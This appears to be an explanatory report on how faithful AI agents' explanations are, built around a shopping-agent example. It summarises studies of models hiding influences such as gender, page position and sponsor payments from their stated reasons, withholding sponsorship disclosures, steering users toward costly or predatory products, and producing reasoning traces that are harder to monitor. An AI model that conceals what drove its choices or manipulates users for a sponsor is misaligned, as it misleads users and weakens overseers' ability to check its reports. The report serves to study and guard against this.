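Mayne and colleagues call an explanation egregiously unfaithful when all five predictors predict wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations met this definition, depending on the model, with rates of 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures may overstate the harm, because they include cases the predictors would have got wrong without any explanation.

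One of GPT-5.2's failures came from a moral dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers on both sides, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men, though by its stated principle the car should still have gone straight. Its explanation never mentioned gender. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

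A personal agent could fail in the same way with a calendar. Suppose it declines a lunch invitation that conflicts with a gym session and explains that it doesn't move existing commitments. A user who takes that as a rule will be surprised when the agent moves the gym session for a dinner the following week.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble putting technical judgements into words, although the dilemma looks like concealment of a bias. On the income task, egregious failures became more common when a person's education or occupation changed, but not when their sex, race or age did. On the breast cancer task, the radiation therapy feature raised the failure rate the most, by 83%. This pattern fits "mistaken" better than "dishonest". But the tasks gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold if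 the models had one.

### Explanations by a model that did not decide

Any sensible explanation of a model's answer might help a reader predict the model's next answer, even if a different model wrote the explanation. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with another model's explanations |
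|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, even against explanations from stronger models. Mayne and colleagues see this as evidence that models know some things about themselves that an outsider doesn't. The models may have some access to their own decision process, or they may have learned facts about their habits during training. Experiments in which models report how much weight they give each attribute examine that question more directly.

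The advantage is small, however, because explanations from models that took no part in the decision delivered roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The models' own explanations may still be true. Models from different companies may weigh age and chest pain in similar ways, and one model's guess about another would then often be right. But the small advantage limits what the test can show, since an explanation can score well just because the model decided as most models would. Explanations may be least reliable when the agent has done something odd, which is when a user is most likely to ask for one.

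This evidence has two further limits for users of personal agents. The predictors were language models, and a lay reader may learn more or less from the same explanation. The tasks were also yes-or-no judgements based on a short list of features, whereas a shopping agent chooses among many listings after several searches. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average score may not give enough assurance where a single failure is serious.

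A supplier could still adapt the method to purchases by changing a price or noise figure in a recorded purchase, having a predictor guess the new choice from the agent's explanation, and then running the choice again. This test would expose the agent that said its purchase was "as quiet as the budget allows" but switched to machine A above $680.

### Asking what would have changed the choice

A user could skip the predictor and ask the agent at what price it would have bought A instead. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can answer such questions about themselves.

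A good answer must be valid, meaning the change it describes would alter the decision, and should be minimal, meaning no smaller change would do so. Mayne illustrates this with a patient whose blood pressure is 135 and whom a model rates as high risk. Suppose the model would switch to low risk at 110. An answer of "80" would be valid but give the doctor little information. An answer of "130" would be wrong, and a doctor who relied on it might prescribe a treatment that left the model's assessment unchanged.

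The researchers built three small datasets, on income, house prices and heart disease, that contained every possible combination of two to four features. They collected seven models' predictions for every combination, so they knew exactly where each model's decisions changed. Then they asked each model to alter each case so that its own answer would flip, and checked the altered case in a new session.

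When the request didn't say how large the change should be, the models made large changes that nearly always worked. The changes OpenAI's o3 gave worked every time. When asked what would raise a house's price above $1.5 million, o3 gave the largest house the dataset allowed in 46% of cases, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of answers gave the smallest change that would have worked.

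When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the models often suggested changes that were too small to alter it. On the income data, the share of valid answers fell from 97.1% to 36.3%. The share of answers that gave exactly the smallest change rose to an average of 14.9% across the datasets, and no model got above 32% on any of them.

Randomness does not explain the failures, because Llama 3.3 70B's invalid answers on the income data mostly stayed invalid when the researchers reworded the prediction question 50 times. Poor arithmetic does not explain them either, at least for the better models, since o3 never failed a separate test of identifying which altered case was closest to the original. The researchers also read 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model and found that it never tried to work out how it would respond itself, but treated the question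 as one about some other system. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. However, the study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its score. Mayne and colleagues suggest this is because ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own behaviour in another session.

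These results do not contradict the positive NSG scores. A reader can learn from an explanation that price and noise mattered, and in which direction, without learning at what point the decision would change. For example, an agent might choose B but switch to A if B cost more than $680. "I would have bought A if B had cost $2,000" is then valid but useless, because $2,000 is so far above the threshold. "I would have bought A if B had cost $645" sounds more informative but is false.

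Rerunning the choice is better than asking the model about it, because the result comes from the agent's behaviour rather than its account of itself. Suppose the agent bought B at $640 and the limit is $700. The harness can try $670, where the agent still buys B, then $690, where it buys A, and then $680, where it buys B. The switch is therefore between $680 and $690. This works only if the agent chooses consistently and switches once as the price rises.

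### From reasoning to announcement to purchase

Many agents write out some reasoning, state a decision and then act. The decision may not follow from the reasoning, or the action may not match the decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured these two mismatches separately in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker.

Poker suits the purpose because a simple rule gives a definite answer at every turn. A player estimates the chance of winning the hand and compares it with the pot odds, the share of the final pot that the player must pay to stay in. In the main test, the agent wrote down both numbers and the rule. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. The agent then stated its decision on a separate line and made its move.

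The agents' moves almost always matched their stated decisions. The mismatch rate was 0.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang used a simple program to extract the decisions from the agents' free text, the apparent rate rose to 26% for Haiku and 22% for Gemini. Most of these apparent mismatches were errors by the program. If an agent wrote that it could call but that raising was stronger, for example, the program often picked the wrong move.

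The reasoning was less dependable. In one poker hand, Haiku put its chance of winning at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. Its own rule required a raise, because 0.42 was well above the threshold of 0.217. It called instead, and its stated reason was that the hand had only marginal strength. Errors of this kind made up 33.4% of the Haiku errors that Wang could classify, and the rest came from bad estimates or close decisions. For DeepSeek the share was only 8.4%, so the problem varies greatly between models.

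In 99.5% of its lapses, Haiku played more cautiously than its stated rule required. Random slips in arithmetic would not produce that pattern, so something other than the rule was influencing its play. When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats, the share of decisions that broke the rule fell by only about half, from 13.9% to 6.8%.

A shopping agent goes through the same two steps when it announces a purchase and then makes it. The poker rates may not apply to shopping, but if they did, an announcement such as "I am going to order machine B for $640" would reliably predict the order. The harness should still compare the two, because the check takes little computation and a 0.7% mismatch rate would mean that about two orders in 300 differed from the announcement. Since Wang's text-reading program failed, the agent should probably also put the product and the price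 in fixed fields, so that no program has to extract them from a paragraph.

The reason an agent gives before announcing its decision deserves more suspicion than the announcement. Suppose the agent writes that B costs $80 more than A but is 6 decibels quieter, that the user will pay up to $10 per decibel, and that it will therefore buy B. B actually costs about $13.33 more per decibel, which is over the limit the agent stated. The order would match the announcement, every figure from the listings would be right, and a user who skimmed the explanation would probably approve it. A few lines of ordinary code could catch the error if the agent had to enter the price difference, the noise difference and the limit separately.

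This check can show that a stated reason is wrong or incomplete, when the stated rule doesn't lead to the purchase. But passing the check doesn't prove that the reason is faithful, because the agent could have chosen B first and then written down a limit that fits.

### Reasoning traces as explanations

The model writes a reasoning trace before it acts, so the trace, unlike a later explanation, can influence the decision. But the trace may still leave out something that affected the decision.

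Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using hints like the one about the professor. Models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their traces. The models were from an earlier generation, and the method is no longer useful for the reason already given, but the study showed that a detailed trace can omit what changed the answer.

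*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two easier measurements. Legibility is whether a person can follow the trace, and coverage is whether the trace contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. The paper distinguishes both from faithfulness. A trace that compared the two washing machines line by line and arrived at B could score well on both measurements and still not reflect how the model chose.

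Traces are also harder to use than explanations a model writes for the user. Mayne and colleagues compared the two for the Qwen 3 models and found that the explanations helped predictors more. The traces averaged 722 words and the explanations 135, so the relevant points may have been harder to find in the traces. A lay user who opens a trace to learn why the agent spent $640 would face the same problem.

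Traces may also become less informative. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces, partly because better-trained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from the UK AI Security Institute's own tests that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A supplier should therefore keep traces for anyone who investigates a bad purchase, but should not present them to users as the reason for the purchase.

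### Training reasons and decisions to agree

Companies may be able to train models to give more faithful reasons. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* by comparing the words in a question that influenced a model's answer with those that influenced its explanation. One method, LIME, repeatedly blanks out some of the question's words and measures how much less likely the model becomes to produce the same text. Applying it to both the answer and the explanation gives two rankings of the question's words by influence.

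Spearman's rank correlation turns the two rankings into a score:

score = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (m × (m² − 1))

Here m is the number of words and d is the difference between a word's two ranks. A score of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are opposite. Suppose the agent's choice of B depended on brand, price, noise and delivery, in that order, while its explanation depended on noise, price, delivery and brand. The rank differences are 3 for brand, 0 for price, 2 for noise and 1 for delivery. Their squares add up to 14, so the score is 1 − 84/60 = −0.4. The negative score means that the words that mattered more to the decision tended to matter less to the explanation.

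Admoni and colleagues collected over 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models answering multiple-choice questions. The explanations agreed only weakly with what drove the decisions. On a set of common-sense questions, the larger model's agreement score averaged 0.18 by the LIME method. Scores could also vary widely among five explanations of the same decision, with the worst averaging 0.05 and the best 0.31. On a question about sailing, the words "sails" and "windy" drove the smaller model's answer, but its worst explanation was mainly about calm seas.

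The researchers then trained the models on pairs of explanations, the best and worst of each five, to make the better kind more likely. For the larger model, average agreement on the common-sense questions rose by 13%, from 0.182 to 0.206, and agreement for the worst explanations rose by 57%, from 0.050 to 0.079. Accuracy hardly changed. Training on the good explanations alone cut average agreement to 0.107, so the contrast with bad examples seems to have been necessary.

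These gains are modest, start from a low base, and depend on how agreement is measured. Training that raised agreement as measured by LIME did little to raise it under a second method, which follows the model's internal calculations, and vice versa. When each method was used to pick the best of five explanations, the two picked the same one about a fifth of the time, as would be expected by chance. A supplier that advertised more faithful explanations would have to say how it had measured them, and the improvement might not show up under a different measure.

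Three annotators rated the plausibility of 80 explanations on a three-point scale, and the average was 2.92 before training and 2.88 after it, so human readers would not have noticed the improvement. Admoni and colleagues collected these ratings only to check that training had not made the writing worse. But the ratings also illustrate that an explanation can be convincing even when it agrees only weakly with the decision. Agreement was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones, so even an agent whose explanations matched its decisions perfectly could buy the wrong washing machine.

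In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a related method that rewards a model when its reasoning trace is informative about its final output. They tried it on three models whose traces had become less useful, for example because earlier training had compressed them, and all three became easier to monitor. The method is practical for a company because it needs no human labels, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a trace can accurately predict a purchase without having caused it.

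Training can also narrow the gap by changing the decisions. In Admoni and colleagues' experiments, agreement was generally highest when the retrained model both made the choice and explained it. Changing the decisions may be more useful for a shopping agent, because a user who has read that the agent pays up to $15 per decibel wants the next purchase to follow that limit, even if the limit had little to do with the last one.

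## Influences that the stated reasons leave out: page position and payment

An agent that reports buying machine B because it is quieter may also have favoured B because it appeared at the top of the results page, or because the company running the agent earns a commission on it. A user can't detect either influence from a single purchase, but an experimenter who controls the shop can do so by repeating the purchase many times with the page rearranged.

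### Measuring the pull of the top row

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop called ACES. It sold eight kinds of product, including washing machines, with eight real Amazon listings for each kind. The agent saw a screenshot of the eight listings in two rows of four. The researchers told it that the shopper had no particular requirements and asked it to pick something that would suit a typical person.

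For each kind of product, ACES generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and changing the prices, ratings and review counts by random amounts. It also assigned tags at random, including "Sponsored" for one to four products and "Overall Pick" for one. Because chance alone decides which products go in the top row, any advantage there comes from the row itself, whereas in a real shop those products may sell well because they are better.

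Allouah and colleagues then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for studying choices among several options. It gives each product a score, U, which adds up contributions from its row, column, tags, price, rating and number of reviews, plus a fixed amount for the product itself. The chance that the agent picks product j is

P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + exp(U_2) + … + exp(U_8))

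Fitting the model means finding the contributions that best account for the agent's choices. For Claude Sonnet 4, the top row contributed 1.224. Since exp(1.224) is about 3.4, the odds are 3.4 to 1 that the agent will prefer a product in the top row to an identical one directly below it. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of choosing a particular washing machine in the bottom row, or odds of 1 to 9. Moving the machine to the top row raises the odds to 3.4 to 9, or a chance of about 27%.

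| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Add 0.1 to the rating | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Add a "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

In the model, a seller whose product moved to the top row could raise its price by 113% without making the product less attractive to Claude Sonnet 4. The figure is 91% for GPT-4.1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two larger figures are rough because few prices in the experiment changed by that much.

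The models were also biased towards different columns, so a shop can't solve the problem by finding one neutral layout. GPT-4.1 was biased towards the far left, Claude Sonnet 4 towards the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash towards the right-hand side. Poor reading of screenshots doesn't explain the bias, because it remained when the researchers replaced the page with a plain list of product data. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product's odds of being chosen were about 7.5 times as high in first place on that list as in last place.

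### Telling the agent to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues found that telling the models not to be influenced by position helped only slightly. The odds in favour of the top row fell from about 3.5:1 to 2.8:1 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 2.9:1 to 2.7:1 for GPT-4.1.

Adding that the user was price sensitive worked better. Claude Sonnet 4 still favoured the top row by 1.8 to 1, but it gave price so much more weight that the top position made up for a price only about 11% higher, instead of one roughly twice as high. Telling an agent what to look for may therefore protect a user more than telling it what to disregard.

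Biases also change without the user doing anything. During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had slightly favoured the bottom row, while the release favoured the top row by about 1.8 to 1. One Fitbit watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points, although the watch itself had not changed. A supplier that measured its agent's bias and told users about it would have to repeat the measurement after every update.

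### Order effects in other experiments

In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models on a simpler choice. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must put the better product in the shopping cart. The researchers' software, ABxLab, alters the pages before the agent sees them.

In one set of trials, the two products had the same rating but prices up to 50% apart. Claude Sonnet 4 was 38 percentage points less likely to choose whichever product it viewed first. Being cheaper raised a product's chances by only 20 points, which was not statistically significant, so order could easily have cost the user money. GPT-5 did much better, as order changed its choices by 2 points and price by 76. Gemini 2.5 Pro, another leading model at the time, was 47 points more likely to choose the second product when ratings and prices were both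 equal.

Cherep and colleagues also gave the choices to 30 people, using pairs that differed in both price and rating. Order shifted their choices by 4 points, which could have been chance. On the same pairs it shifted GPT-5's choices by 17 points and those of the small model GPT-4.1 Nano by 89.

*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) compared five models with data on human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents searched more widely than people do, and a low rank reduced a listing's chance of being inspected less than it does with people. But the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. Inspection is an earlier step than the choice in ACES, where the agent sees all eight products at once. It also affects explanations, because an agent can't tell its user why it rejected a machine it never looked at.

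ACES and ABxLab tested models from 2025 or earlier. A current agent's bias may be weaker, stronger or in the opposite direction, and only a new test of that agent can establish which.

### Whether the explanations mention position

Allouah and colleagues required each agent to explain, before choosing, which factors influenced its decision and what made the chosen product superior. But they analysed explanations only from failures in a separate set of tests, where one product was plainly best, such as the cheapest of eight otherwise identical listings. In some failures the agent treated all the listings as the same. In others it recognised the best one and gave no reason for passing it over, or dismissed the lower price as a display error. The researchers do not report what agents wrote about page position.

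ABxLab also did not check whether the agents' reasoning mentioned product order. Cherep and colleagues had GPT-4o search the reasoning for mentions of price, ratings and persuasive messages such as "This product is a best seller!"

These experiments show that position influences agents, but they don't measure how often agents leave it out of their reasons. Agents seem likely to omit it often, since people who review a washing machine rarely write that they bought it because it was in the top row. Someone could easily check this by rerunning ACES, whose code is public, and counting the explanations that mention position.

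A supplier can correct for page position without relying on the agent's explanation. The harness could shuffle the listings before each of ten runs and order machine B only if B wins most of them. If B won nine, the agent could tell the user that B won nine out of ten runs in random order, and the record would confirm it. If A and B each won five, the agent should report that it had no firm preference. The comparison would take about ten times as much computing, which is easier to justify for a $640 machine than for toothpaste.

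### Sponsored labels and sponsors' instructions

A sponsor can influence an agent by paying the shop or the company that operates the agent. A shop can give a paid product a better position and label it "Sponsored". In ACES, all three models were slightly less likely to choose products with this label, but that does not cancel the benefit of the better position. With Claude Sonnet 4, a labeled product moved to the top row would still have about three times its original odds of being chosen.

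An operator can instead instruct the agent to favour a sponsor, usually in the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user normally does not see. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond to such instructions. They cast each model as a flight-booking assistant and suggested that it prioritise airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Because this was only a suggestion, the model could still put the customer first. The model then chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one at nearly twice the price.

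Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64.1% of customers who seemed well off and 48.6% of those who seemed poor. The models had to guess customers' wealth from details in the request, but a personal agent with access to its user's bank account would not.

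In another test, the customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor. Models often brought up a sponsored flight anyway, and on average they did not disclose the sponsorship in 65% of those cases. GPT-5.1 failed to disclose it in 89% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 98%. Wu and colleagues call this concealment, although a missing disclosure does not prove that the model meant to hide anything. They found no false statements about cost, duration or stopovers, so a customer who checked those facts would still not learn why the model had mentioned the flight.

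Claude Opus 4.5 had one of the lowest rates of recommending the more expensive flight but one of the highest rates of non-disclosure, so a supplier has to test for both. It also has to test its own safeguards, because GPT-5.1's rate of recommending the sponsored flight often exceeded 90% even when Wu and colleagues instructed it to act only in the customer's interest.

### What a user can do about it

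In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on two OpenAI models and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models recommended the more expensive flight in 46.9% of trials. The researchers then added a short instruction to the customer's message and measured the rate again.

| Added to the customer's message | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
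|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Maier and colleagues recommend asking for a table, but the most effective instruction also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight. That rule alone achieved most of the reduction, and the study did not test a table without it. The rule is of limited use to someone who wants a quiet washing machine and is willing to pay more for it. That user would have to state how much extra the agent may spend on a quieter machine.

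The replication also casts doubt on exact rates of concealment, because both studies used a language model to judge the replies. GPT-4o found undisclosed sponsorship in 33% of 1,000 replies, while gpt-oss-120b found it in 5% of the same replies.

Early in the replication, the judge was mistakenly given the models' reasoning traces along with their replies. The measured rate of concealment fell to 3% because the words "Sponsoring Partners" appeared in the traces. Some models had thus written about the sponsors in their reasoning but left them out of the reply. An investigator with the traces could therefore discover the influence, unlike a customer who sees only the reply.

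Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o to promote sponsors that were payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest. Both models promoted them to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials. This case should most worry someone who lets an agent handle money, and neither study found a remedy for it.

### How sponsored advice affects people

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which people made the final choice. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, each picked one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books on offer to be "sponsored", so a participant choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others used a chatbot running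 on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that put sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
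| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Participants chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot that only listed them first as with the search page, so the difference came from persuasion. Labels and a warning lowered the rate of choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Hiding the intent made the chatbot less persuasive, but participants still chose sponsored books far more often than with the search page, and very few could tell which books were sponsored.

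The chatbots rarely invented facts. They used 67 more words on average to describe sponsored books, and they described the others flatly or added caveats. Salvi and colleagues found that criticizing the alternatives predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than praising that book did, although they did not vary these techniques experimentally. A comparison of machines A and B could mislead a user in the same way if it described B accurately and A grudgingly.

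The study found no harm on one measure, whether participants kept the book they had chosen or took $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant differences between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group that had faced persuasion and by 3.2 points in the neutral chatbot group. It fell by 1.2 points in the search page group, which was not a significant change.

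Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the chatbots created real conviction, but it is weaker evidence that steering is harmless. The catalogue came from lists of the decade's best books, and the sponsored ones were chosen at random, so they were probably as good as the rest. Participants also paid nothing for them, whereas a sponsored flight at twice the price harms even a customer who is happy with it. Someone who prefers a book to $1 might still have preferred a different book.

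### A faithful reason can hide an interest

A sponsor can even influence a purchase without changing the model that makes the choice. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) used one model to ask a simulated customer a question and another to recommend one of two products. Only the first model was told which product was sponsored.

After neutral questions, the recommender chose the sponsored product in 16 of 40 cases (40%). The rate stayed the same when Li told the questioner that the platform would benefit from a sale but instructed it to remain helpful. The rate rose to 70% when Li told the questioner to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and avoid asking about its rival's main strength. A judge model checked 20 of the steered cases and rated the recommendation consistent with the visible evidence in all of them.

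When buying a washing machine, the agent might ask whether the user cares more about noise or colour, and never mention price. The user answers "noise", and the agent buys B and reports that it chose B because the user cares about noise. That reason is faithful, because the answer did lead to the choice, but the sponsor had picked the question. Li's customers and products were artificial, and the instruction that worked was deliberately one-sided, so the test shows what is possible but not what any shop actually does.

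This is the main argument for disclosing interests as well as reasons to users. A better explanation from the recommender would not help, because the recommender has no information about the sponsor. Rerunning the choice at different prices would not reveal the sponsor either if the same question preceded every run.

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) proposes measuring commercial influence as the chance that a system recommends a product with the commercial intervention in place, minus the chance without it. In Li's test, that is 70% − 40%, or 30 percentage points. A supplier can run this comparison on its own agent, but outsiders usually can't, because they don't control the system prompt.

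Disclosing an interest is also much easier than explaining a choice, because a company can look up who pays it. Human agents already have to disclose such payments.

Users now mostly depend on companies' own statements about whether payment influences answers. According to Qiu and Mei's survey of official documents in May 2026, OpenAI said that the ads below ChatGPT's answers did not influence the answers, and Anthropic said that Claude would remain free of ads. Meta said that it might use conversations with its AI to personalise ads, but its documents did not disclose any paid placement in the AI's answers.

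### Whether disclosure is worth having if labels fail

Salvi and colleagues warned participants and labelled the books, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored one. If disclosure makes so little difference, requiring it might only give companies an excuse to carry on.

The labels may still have had a modest benefit, since a rough calculation from the published standard errors gives a range from a 12-point reduction to a 1-point increase in the share of participants choosing sponsored books. Choosing a sponsored book is also not a mistake if it is as good as the others. But labels are still inadequate as a main defence, because even a 12-point reduction would have left about half the participants choosing sponsored books.

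A better reply is that the labels identified the sponsored books without making clear that the chatbot was arguing for them. Participants who had seen the labels changed their minds after the debriefing about as often as those who had not, which suggests that they learned something new from it. A more useful disclosure for the washing machine might read: "We earn $30 if you buy B. Without our sponsor's instruction, the agent chose A in eight of ten runs." None of these studies tested such a disclosure, so it may not work better than a label.

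Disclosure can also help people other than the buyer, even if the buyer doesn't notice the label. A reviewer could compare the payments behind different agents, and a regulator could check whether a supplier's statement matched the system prompt in its records.

None of this protects someone whose agent buys while they are asleep, because they would read the disclosure only after the agent had placed the order. For such purchases, removing the influence makes more sense than disclosing it. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives and having independent auditors inspect system prompts. Li's test implies that the separation must cover every part of the agent, including the part that asks the questions. A supplier could still earn a commission on machine B, and should disclose it, but the agent would receive no instruction to favour B.

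## Whether a model can report its own decision criteria

Shuffling the products on a shop page shows whether being in the top row affects which one an agent picks. A user who wants better purchases next time also needs to know how the agent weighs product attributes, such as how many dollars it will spend to avoid a decibel of noise. Asking the agent would be the easiest way to find out, if its answer were accurate.

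Researchers can't easily check whether an ordinary agent is able to report its own decision criteria. They can estimate how much weight it gives each factor from a long series of choices and compare that with what it reports, but a match is only weak evidence that the agent has information about itself. Most people want a washing machine to be cheap and quiet, and a model trained on their reviews could choose cheap, quiet machines and name those criteria without any such information. To rule this out, researchers can give a model preferences that nobody could guess and then ask it what they are.

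### Planting preferences and asking for them

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, could report their own decision criteria. They made up 100 characters, each choosing one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, was buying a condo, and Thor a refrigerator. Each choice involved five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

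A character chooses whichever of two options has the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each w is a weight, and each x is the value of an attribute, rescaled so that attributes in different units can be added up.

The researchers trained both models on 50 choices per character, or 5,000 in all. The examples showed which option the character preferred but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used logistic regression to estimate the weights that best accounted for these either-or choices. The estimated weights had a correlation with the planted ones of .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o mini, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The training had therefore largely worked.

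In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to consider a choice for each character and report only the five weights. They asked ten times per character and averaged the answers. The models could not work out the weights from their own choices, because those choices did not appear in these conversations.

| Correlation between reported weights and the weights behind the choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
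|---|---|---|
| Planted preferences, reports from the original model without the training | .10 | −.01 |
| Planted preferences, after training on choices | .54 | .50 |
| Planted preferences, after further training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Preferences nobody planted, before training on reports | .46 | .40 |
| Preferences nobody planted, after training on reports | .71 | .70 |

The original models had never seen the characters' choices, and their guesses barely matched the correct weights, so common sense can't explain the .54. For the further training, Plunkett and colleagues showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

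The last two rows come from 100 characters who had not appeared in the training, so the models relied on their own assumptions about, for example, which cereal Jean Valjean would like. This case is the closest to a shopping agent, whose preferences nobody has deliberately trained. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, though, because common sense could shape both the choice of cereal and the reported weights, and some of the improvement may come from practice with the scale.

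### What a correlation of .74 leaves open

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. The reports therefore account for about 55% of the variation when the correlation is .74, but only 29% when it is .54.

A correlation of .74 leaves a large error for a single attribute. Weights drawn evenly between −100 and 100 have a standard deviation of about 58 points. If the weights behind the choices had the same spread, the best estimate of one from its reported value would typically miss by about 39 points.

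People are not much better at reporting their own decision criteria. The highest correlation that Plunkett and colleagues cite for human self-reports of this kind is about .80, which leaves 36% of the variance unexplained. A human shopper might also misjudge how much the noise had affected the choice.

To see how such an error could affect an explanation, suppose the agent scores washing machines only on price and noise. It rescales price so that $500 is 0 and $700 is 1, and noise so that 45 decibels is 0 and 60 is 1. Both weights are negative because a higher price or more noise makes a machine worse.

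| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Price, rescaled | $560 → 0.3 | $640 → 0.7 |
| Noise, rescaled | 54 dB → 0.6 | 48 dB → 0.2 |
| Score with the real weights (price −40, noise −60) | −12 − 36 = **−48** | −28 − 12 = **−40** |
| Score with the reported weights (price −60, noise −40) | −18 − 24 = **−42** | −42 − 8 = **−50** |

The agent buys B because B's score of −40 is higher than A's −48. If it then reports weights of −60 for price and −40 for noise, those weights imply that it should have bought A.

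With its real weights, the agent will pay $20 to avoid one decibel, but with the reported weights it would pay only about $8.89. B costs an extra $13.33 per decibel avoided, so it is worth choosing under the real weights but not under the reported ones. A user who believed the report would think the agent was careful with money and might tell it to care more about quiet, which would make the real problem worse.

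The harness could catch this contradiction with the same kind of arithmetic check as for a stated price limit. The scores tie when both weights are −50, so errors of just over 10 points in each weight are enough to make the scores favour the wrong machine. Passing the check is weak evidence that the reported weights are accurate, because weights of −20 and −80 also favour B but imply that the agent would pay about $53 per decibel.

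Even a perfect correlation between reported and actual weights would not guarantee the right trade-off. If the model added 30 points to every weight it reported, the correlation would still be 1, but the weights of −40 for price and −60 for noise would become −10 and −30, doubling the implied price of a decibel from $20 to $40. The trade-off also depends on the range each weight covers. If the price scale ran from $300 to $1,000, the original weights would imply $70 per decibel.

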